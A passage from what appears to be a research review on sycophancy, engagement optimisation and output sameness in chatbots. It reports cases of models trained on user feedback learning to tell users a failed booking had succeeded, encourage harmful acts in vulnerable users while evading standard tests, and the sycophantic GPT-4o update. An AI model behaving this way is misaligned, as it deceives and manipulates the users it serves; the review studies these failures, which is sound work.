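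| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user to the same degree. Where they differed, raters often preferred the one that agreed more when the user was right, as good raters should. This weakens the claim that people simply reward flattery. But if most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will usually prefer agreement for good reason, and a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward it even when the user is wrong.

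Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters, ordinary users judging replies to their own messages, favoured agreement most strongly on invalid claims about morals and relationships. This fits the conjecture that raters are more biased when they judge replies to their own prompts. But the comparison can't isolate that effect, because the datasets differ in other ways too. Community Alignment, for instance, recruited annotators in five countries specifically to capture diverse values.

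### Emoji, stock wording and closing questions

AI judges can reward emoji even though people apparently don't. Zhang and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies in several datasets and found that GPT-4 favoured emoji, while Chatbot Arena voters did not. They also tested pairs of replies that were identical except that one had its emoji removed, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emoji 87% of the time. Six open preference models chose it between 15% and 97% of the time, so whether training rewards emoji depends heavily on which model scores the replies.

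People seem to like a little enthusiasm. In the Chatbot Arena data, 18.5% of preferred replies contained exclamation marks, compared with 15.8% of rejected ones, and an affirmative tone was also slightly more common in preferred replies. However, the preferred replies were also longer, so they had more chances to contain an exclamation mark. GPT-4 Turbo's preference is easier to interpret because the model was choosing between matched pairs. It chose the version with exclamation marks 80.5% of the time and the version with an affirmative tone 89% of the time.

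The closest test of stock wording looked at single words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that training on human feedback had probably made more common, then asked people to choose between versions of scientific abstracts with more or fewer of them. Participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time when the abstract contained "nuanced". Readers may have come to notice and dislike that word, as earlier research found with "delve". Raters could therefore reward a formula until they recognise it, although a single word is weak evidence for this.

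Scientific abstracts are very different from a reply about a cancelled bus. No one appears to have tested whether raters reward sentence-level formulas such as "This isn't just about a bus. It's about who gets to belong."

In the one fairly direct test of closing questions, replies that used them lost slightly more often than they won. Findeis and colleagues used an AI model to label which of two Chatbot Arena replies was more inclined to end with a follow-up question, then compared the labels with people's votes. The strength of the relationship was −0.03, meaning that in 100 comparisons such replies lost about three more than they won. The strength was 0.17 for more structured formatting and 0.16 for greater length. The result is a correlation, and some of the losing replies may have asked for clarification when the user wanted an answer. Still, it does not support the idea that models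 learned to end with a question because voters liked it.

A closing question is more likely to be rewarded when the training signal counts the user's next message. No study appears to have given human raters pairs of texts that differ only in the closing question, or only in a request to comment or share. Sharma and colleagues' 23 features included friendliness, empathy and how far a reply captivates the reader, but neither praise nor a closing question.

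### Quick judgements by strangers

Most of the human evidence comes from quick choices between two replies. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, crowd workers judged at most three pairs per feature in a task of about four minutes. They saw only single-turn exchanges in English, in which the model flattered someone else's opinion. The even split on flattery might not hold for people asking about their own lives, and Cheng and colleagues note that users often prefer sycophantic models.

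The raters in these studies may also differ from the ones companies employ. Companies have published little about who their raters are, so *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) recruited 201 people in India for a test of overused words.

Rewriting replies to make artificial pairs can also make a feature stand out more than it would in an ordinary reply. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this as one reason raters' choices on their pairs differed from the labels in the training data. Past comparisons avoid this problem, but the warmer reply in them may also be longer, better organised or written by a stronger model.

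Both methods record approval at a single moment, and these studies did not go back to the raters later. Their results therefore can't show whether people would still endorse a reply that made a good first impression. "You're absolutely right to ask" might be pleasant once but irritating after a month of daily use, and advice that felt supportive might turn out badly.

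## Training for engagement: simulated audiences and products in use

Developers can also train a model on an audience's reactions instead of raters' comparisons. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this for social media posts, sales pitches and campaign speeches, using another language model to simulate the audience. They report that on social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. The last two increases are relative to very low starting rates.

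### Posts that compete for likes

El and Zou began with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked each model to write two posts for each of 1,024 news articles, with each post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers, each with a short biography of a film character, such as Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz. Each reader wrote thoughts about the two posts and chose one to "like".

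The researchers compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing post and trained the model to produce text like the post most readers chose, including the reasoning the model had written before it. Text feedback adds a second task, in which the model learns to predict what each reader thought. Unlike a vote, a reader's comment can indicate which part of a post worked.

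Trained and untrained models then wrote posts about another 1,024 articles, and the simulated readers chose between their posts. GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation and for encouragement of unsafe, harmful or illegal acts.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Disinformation, before → after | Unsafe encouragement, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
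| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The quotable figures all come from Qwen trained with text feedback. The "7.5%" gain means its posts won 57.5% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. Disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Unsafe encouragement rose from about 16 posts to 19, a change too small to show much. GPT-4o checked each set of posts three times, and one of its counts for the untrained model was higher than two of its counts for the trained model.

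"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o found a number or quantitative claim in the post that was not in the article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. This check would flag a correct figure that the trained model had learned elsewhere and miss a false claim with no number in it.

Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular, so the two don't have to rise together. The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests, but disinformation rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method, and unsafe encouragement fell in three. Before training on either audience, Qwen scored 2.70% for disinformation in this experiment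 and 1.66% in the other, so differences of about one percentage point could be chance. Qwen's rise of three points with the film characters is less likely to be chance.

A result from the campaign speeches bears more directly on engagement-bait style because it measures formulaic language. GPT-4o checked the speeches for charged populist language, such as "take back" and "the system is broken". Selection by an audience made this language more common in every combination of the two models, two training methods and two audiences. With the film characters as the audience, the share of Qwen's speeches containing it rose from 27% to 30%. El and Zou did not count praise, closing questions or requests for comments. The paper's summary of the election task also mixes results from the two models, pairing Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's increases in populism and disinformation.

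### What simulated readers cannot do

A simulated reader has to like one of the two posts, while real readers can scroll past both, look up the death toll, or recognise a phrase they have already seen ten times that day. El and Zou accept that real people might punish invented facts, which would weaken the effect. They also warn that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style. This is a serious concern because the AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose flattering replies much more often than people did.

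The researchers tested one model's sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants chose between pitches written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, and the simulated shoppers had chosen it in 55.9%. This is good evidence that the simulation can predict which pitch people find more attractive. It is weaker evidence of what happens after the purchase, for example when a buyer discovers that a watch case advertised as silicone is made of something else.

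El and Zou did not run a similar test with news posts. Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn study involved real readers but did not control how the models were trained. Even a perfect simulation of likes would not show whether the posts started a discussion, because readers can like a post without replying to it.

### Earlier experiments with chatbots

Researchers were already rewarding chatbots for long conversations before ChatGPT. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a reward for the nth message in a conversation of N messages:

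reward = γ^(N − n) · N

The discount γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9 and the conversation has 10 messages, the last message earns 10 points and the first earns about 3.9. Messages near the end earn the most, and the final message earns more in a longer conversation. Another reward counted signs of laughter, such as "ha" and "lol", in the user's answers. Bots trained with it became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the others, although the reward did not measure either quality.

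Irvine and colleagues did the opposite, counting the last replies before a user left as unengaging. They trained a small reward model to predict which replies would count as engaging, and their app, Chai, used it to pick the best of four candidate replies (best-of-N selection). The chatbot itself needed no further training.

In live tests, the method made conversations up to 70% longer. A separate 30-day test compared three targets for the reward model. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

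| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues found that optimising a chatbot to avoid replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations, but improved user retention twice as much as optimising for longer chats. "Engagement" therefore covers goals that can favour different replies. The study measured users' behaviour but not the wording of the replies, so its results can't show whether praise or questions produced the gains.

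Some predictors of a long conversation have little to do with usefulness. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines chat logs from heavy users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. People who were already attached to a chatbot might both write such messages and stay longer. But a reward model trained to predict continued chatting would learn the association whatever its cause, and could then favour romantic replies.

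Meta's experiment with Love reactions shows cause and effect more clearly, because Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the same model. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted Love reactions.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
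| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so the 28% increase took them from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The estimate for the lower weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Role-play, relationship support and casual companionship had the largest gains. Replies stayed about the same length, so longer replies don't explain their warmer tone. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

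The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because few users react to a refusal with a heart. Meta used a separate safety score to counter this.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored how far such problems could go without that kind of counterweight. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. KTO suits such ratings because it learns from single replies labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare.

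In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported them, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

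Because these outcomes are unsurprising if every user rewards them, Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because background information in the prompts portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real conversations may give weaker clues, but the experiment shows that average scores can hide harm to a small group of users. The trained models also often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could miss the problem.

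### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how user approval can mislead a company both in training and in the decision to launch. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, combined the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI later concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the model's shift towards sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

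The new model did more than praise people. By OpenAI's own description, it validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Before the launch, most automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. The expert testers did not explicitly flag it either, though some were concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI has since called its decision to launch based on users' favourable reactions "the wrong call".

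Users' ratings influenced the training and then helped the model pass its final test. A flattering reply that got an undeserved thumbs-up during data collection could easily get another during the trial. The testers' impressions were the only check that did not depend on users' immediate approval.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed every change in the update at once, so it doesn't show which one did the most harm.

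In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Whether that would help depends on how a company measures satisfaction. If it counts how many people come back, it is still training for engagement. Asking people a month later whether the advice had been good would measure something other than engagement.

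In the later account, OpenAI adds that sycophancy tests would become part of its launch process, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user trials looked good. OpenAI did not specify which usage patterns it examines in these trials or how much weight it gave them in April. Its accounts do not establish that it trained GPT-4o to prolong conversations.

### Follow-up questions, offers and teasers

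There is less evidence on how assistants end their replies. In the tests without a system prompt, some models offered extra work more than ten times as often as others, so an answer can be useful without such an offer. The rates may differ in the companies' apps.

OpenAI's release notes confirm complaints that ChatGPT used teasers. The March 2026 note lists "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…" as phrasing the company wanted to reduce. The first is a polite offer and the second is close to a clickbait headline, so OpenAI evidently saw a problem with milder teasers too. The note doesn't include how often teasers appeared, what caused them, or whether they had made people send more messages.

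According to another note, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational" in January 2026 through a new system prompt, which is a quick way to change this kind of style. This makes it more plausible that an instruction could also have produced the teasers, as the blog post on system prompts argues, but it is not direct evidence that one did.

Users of companion apps describe more persistent prompting to keep talking. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people reported that their AI companions ended every turn with a follow-up question. After one man talked about feeling a bit down and told his companion that its words had helped, it asked him to say more about how he was feeling now. Another man's companion asked him, as he left for school, to tell it about his day that night. These reports show what some users experience, but not how often it happens. Someone who opens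 a companion app to talk may also welcome a follow-up question that would annoy someone who had only asked for a recipe.

*Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) provides a rare measurement of the effect of asking users questions. It describes a shopping assistant whose developers defined engagement as the average number of exchanges per session and introduced a policy of asking shoppers about their needs instead of pushing products. In a randomised comparison with real customers, the policy made conversations longer. Sales rose slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The questions may well have helped people choose, but they would have added exchanges whether they helped or not, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of usefulness.

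Together with Meta's result, this suggests that whether solicitation increases depends largely on what the developer optimizes for. A developer who counts exchanges has a reason to add questions, but training on heart reactions made questions rarer.

### Do companies optimise for engagement?

Companies differ in what they say about optimising for engagement. Irvine and colleagues, who worked for Chai, wrote that engagement and entertainment are the critical properties to optimise in a social chatbot. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a signal partly because they were associated with users staying active. They suggested exploring retention as a future signal, but cautioned that it is hard to predict from individual replies.

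After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI described ChatGPT's goal as helping people explore ideas, make decisions or imagine possibilities. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. OpenAI added a section to it called "No other objectives" in September 2025 and, in October, guidance against language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. These rules cover how a model should behave in a conversation, but not which figures managers look at when choosing between two versions of it.

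Critics argue that competition will override companies' good intentions. In El and Zou's version, a company keeps the gains from a more persuasive model while the public bears most of the harm from disinformation, so a company that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't. They found some protection in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which rejected their election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

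However, their experiment tests only part of the argument. Both posts in each training pair came from the same model, and the experiment didn't include a careful company losing customers to a careless one. It shows what can happen when a developer selects for an audience's approval, but not whether rivals would force a reluctant developer to do so.

The trend in recent models varies by company. Huang and colleagues checked replies for nine undesirable behaviours, including flattery and engagement hooks. The failure rate of xAI's Grok fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, the largest improvement of any company. Anthropic's Claude Opus models changed little between February and September 2026, from 30.8% to 28.6%, and the open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%. The researchers chose messages that had already drawn bad replies from older models, so these are not failure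 rates in everyday use. A model's overall rate can also improve while a particular fault persists. Across all 26 models, replies failed 54% of the checks for flattery.

Competition may encourage or discourage flattery. Flattery might keep some users, but people also complain about it and can switch to another chatbot. The critics' prediction would be easier to test if companies published how usage figures affect their launch decisions.

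The strongest experimental evidence so far comes from the live trials at Meta and Chai, where training on heart reactions changed a chatbot's style and selecting replies for continued chatting made conversations longer. The evidence that audience feedback can teach a model to deceive or manipulate comes from simulations. The only evidence that users' approval made a leading general-purpose assistant markedly more sycophantic is the GPT-4o incident, in which several changes coincided. No published experiment links ChatGPT's teasers to an engagement target.

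## Comparing training stages: where the sameness of model output begins

To find out where stock phrasing and other kinds of sameness come from, researchers save a copy of a model after each training stage, give every copy the same prompts, and see when the answers start to resemble one another. In most of these comparisons, the largest loss of variety occurs during supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning begins.

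### Wording, meaning and logic

Researchers measure variety by sampling several replies to one prompt and comparing them. The simplest measures are based on wording, such as a count of distinct words and phrases. "The bus never came" and "Our coach failed to arrive" score as varied on such a count because they share no words, even though they mean nearly the same thing.

However, the two sentences mean almost the same thing. To measure similarity in meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They usually compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for near-paraphrases and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The two sentences would score higher with each other than either would with "The driver was very kind."

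Two sentences can share a topic and most of their wording but make different claims. An embedding model may score "The council should restore the bus" and "The council should not restore the bus" as similar, but a classifier trained to recognise contradictions would separate them.

### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used all three kinds of measure on 13 saved copies of the open model Olmo 3 7B. Olmo's developers trained two main versions in the same three stages. The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version, which answers directly, started as the fine-tuned Think model and was then fine-tuned on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.

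Each copy wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, maths problems, stories and questions about contested values. The table shows how much variety of meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
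| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of variety in both versions. Karouzos and colleagues believe Think lost more because it copied only two writers, and the wider range of examples did restore some of what it had lost. Preference tuning then removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Instruct had more left to lose. The two versions differ in several ways, so the comparison can't prove that the examples caused the difference in variety.

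Six other copies went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and code. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model's output much. These copies were also less reliable, solving 50–61% of a set of school maths problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the loss in variety was an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when the researchers looked only at correct answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of it remained. In story writing, which has no correct answers, both versions lost 63% of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

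Think's stories became more varied in wording (the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) as they became more alike in meaning (the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20). This can happen because a model picks each word at random from several likely candidates, so its phrasing varies even if training has led it to favor one idea. Sixteen replies to the bus complaint could call the route a lifeline, a thread or a doorway and still make the same point, and a search for repeated phrases would miss the similarity.

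On one set of questions about values, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning, but its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these contradictions reflect a range of views or incoherence.

### The metaphor experiment

Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that the sameness begins even earlier, in pretraining. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages increased it only modestly. Nearly the same set of requests produced the most uniform answers at every stage.

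Fine-tuning may create the sameness or expose something already in the base model. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a …". None of the metaphors was about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When asked for metaphors about these, the model still favoured one comparison for four of them, such as a river for time. It had learned only the format from the new examples, so the preference for rivers must have come from pretraining.

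In the next step, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor about each test topic to the training examples. The comparison it used appeared in 48–92% of new metaphors if it was already the model's most common one for that topic, and in 1–12% if it was the sixth most common. They also tried food comparisons, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model did not pick up any of these, and its most common metaphor for time was still a river.

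Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up suggests a weaker conclusion, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after seeing it five to seven times. Commercial datasets are far larger and can repeat a pattern much more often. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about "Elias" and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

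The researchers also produced convergence without any fine-tuning. When they gave base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the completions varied, with comparisons ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening, 87% of Llama 3.1's completions compared time to a river, while 85% of OLMo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's compared it to a thief.

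A base model given "Happy to help" as an opening may simply imitate the chatbot conversations in its training data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining text may contain more assistant-like writing.

Chat templates, the hidden markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, may also contribute to the sameness. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, reports that these templates make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even when the model samples its words more randomly.

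### Do raters prefer typical text?

Preference tuning has a larger role in the account that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put forward. They argue that raters favour typical text because people tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. Leaving out random noise, they write the reward for a reply y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · ln π_base(y)

Here r_true(y) is how good the reply really is, π_base(y) is the probability that the base model would write it, and α is the strength of the bias towards typical text. With this reward, the RLHF solution given earlier becomes

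π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(βr_true(y))

where β is again the optimisation pressure. If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the exponent matters. Suppose a base model compares time to a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%. With no bias, training leaves these shares unchanged. If αβ is 1, the river's share rises to 66%, and if αβ is 2, it rises to 78%. Even a weak bias can therefore act as a tie-breaker where many answers would do.

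Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, people tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. But equally correct answers can differ in quality. A base model also gives low probability to clumsy prose, so part of this apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

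Evidence from individual words is also ambiguous. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* reports that almost all the words researchers had identified as overused by AI are more common in output from Llama's instruction-tuned version than from its base version. The instruction-tuned version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the difference.

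Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models as both writers and judges of short stories. After supervised fine-tuning, one family's stories were 9% less surprising per word to a base model from the other family, and the other's were 25% less surprising. DPO did not make the stories more predictable by this measure. Using tuned models as judges could add to the sameness if they came to prefer predictable text. In this study, they were hardly more likely than their base versions to choose the more predictable story, although the data can't rule out a shift of about 5 percentage points on the pairs that differed most.

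Preference tuning could also reduce variety without any bias towards typical text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and proposes a modified penalty. Under the standard one, a view held by most raters can appear in a far larger share of the model's output than the share of raters who hold it, as agreement did in the muscle example.

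In Zhang and colleagues' own test of training stages, supervised fine-tuning reduced variety more than preference tuning did. On a poetry task, the base version of Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4% for variety of meaning. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO, the preference-tuning stage. DPO nearly halved the remaining variety, but more than two-thirds of the total loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

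### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues also use the name Verbalized Sampling for the prompting method they built on their account. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. The idea is that the model still gives the most typical answer, but the most typical answer to a request for a distribution is a spread of jokes. With this method, the preference-tuned Tülu model scored about 30% on the poetry task, up from 10.8%.

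People also noticed the difference, rating pairs of jokes 1.83 with an ordinary prompt and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). But asking for a list of five jokes without probabilities already scored 2.93. The probabilities added more for poems, which scored 1.90 with the ordinary prompt, 2.07 with the list and 2.39 with Verbalized Sampling. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also compared several prompts and got the most variety by asking for all the answers at once.

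The method's success shows that tuned models can still produce answers they rarely give by default. But asking for several answers at once could help no matter why those answers are rare, so the result doesn't show that raters' taste is the cause.

This evidence also weakens a claim by Karouzos and colleagues that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem alone. They tested only one such change, stopping Think from writing out its reasoning. It restored no variety on most tasks, but a different kind of prompt might have restored some.

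### The Artificial Hivemind and the missing human answers

Different companies' models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and gave 100 of them to 25 models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71–0.82, depending on the pair. Some shared phrases, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were asked to describe a range of phone cases and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

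Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1–0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two sensible answers to the same question would score above that baseline. Human answers would too, but Jiang and colleagues collected none for comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70–0.72. The share of pairs above 0.8 was 20% when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 32% when a clustering algorithm did. In the original study, 61% of all same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times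 the share in the stricter baseline, a substantial difference but much smaller than it appeared in the first comparison.

The re-analysis also corrects the original study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, so there was one dominant idea with many rare alternatives. The answers were still very concentrated, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison but stopped because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions.

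Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change training, since changing the sampling method did not solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried five new prompts, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers less similar on average across 12 topics and 15 models. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea, down from 48%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

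*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides some of the missing human comparison with a simpler experiment, in which 105 models gave one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree". One-word answers either match or don't, so no similarity scores are needed. For the tree request, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers, but only 31% of people's first answers in a published survey. Across 20 categories with human data, the most common answer took an average share of 69% among models and 36% among people, and models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American students in about 2004 and had listed several examples each, but the gap is large.

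Parikh also tested models from different training stages. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 58% after DPO. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared the probabilities of the leading answers directly, the base model already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not raise that figure. This fits Fortier and colleagues' view that fine-tuning often exposes a preference learned earlier.

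One stock answer, however, became less common after preference tuning. When asked to "pick a word", the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The OLMo base model never chose it in 199 answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the model chose it 14% of the time, and after DPO, 7%.

### Overused features across models

Single words and metaphors are only a small part of the style of a public post. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, examined style more directly by counting 24 features in the output of 13 models and comparing their frequency with human-written text. On average, the models used "delve into" about 37 times as often as the human texts, and bullet points about 31 times as often. Despite the em dash's reputation as a sign of AI writing, the models used it less than a fifth as often on average, though GPT-4o mini used it more often than people did.

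The highest rate of "delve into" came from a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so tuning can't be the only cause. Mahapatra suggests that prompts push models towards formal explanation, where headings and lists are more common than in writing as a whole. A model that has started a list also tends to continue it.

Mahapatra also compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, found no statistically significant difference in overuse, and concluded that tuning does not make it worse. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Average overuse rose about thirteenfold in one pair, more than doubled in two others and fell slightly in the fourth, so the lack of a statistically significant difference does not rule out a real effect.

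No model began a sentence with "Certainly" or "Absolutely", the features closest to validation. The prompts covered general topics, so this is only weak evidence of how models respond to someone's opinion.

### The share due to preference tuning

Preference tuning accounts for 23 of the 66 percentage points of variety lost in Olmo 3's Instruct version, or about a third, and for 29% of the loss in Tülu 3 70B's poems. In Olmo 3's Think version, it removed only 4 points, while supervised fine-tuning removed 62. In these open models, preference tuning therefore probably directly caused between a small fraction and about a third of the loss in variety of meaning.

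The preference stage's share of the lost variety depends on earlier training, because a stage can remove only the variety that previous stages left. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make answers either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. If a developer fine-tunes on a broad set of example answers, most of the loss could therefore come at the preference stage.

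These comparisons also count any habits copied from older, preference-tuned models as an effect of supervised fine-tuning. For instance, some of the training examples for Olmo 3's Instruct version came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Even the loss of variety at the preference stage is weak evidence about people's taste, because AI models wrote or judged many of Olmo 3's comparisons. The stage-by-stage evidence all comes from open models, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the intermediate versions needed to repeat the comparison on their chatbots. None of these studies counted sentence-level formulas such as "This isn't just about a bus" at each stage, so it is unknown when models start using them.

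## Studies of people who write with AI help

The sameness of model output carries over into public discussion only if people keep the words or ideas a model gives them. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, ran one of the first controlled experiments on this. Their experiment is still unusual because it compares a tuned model with a base model.

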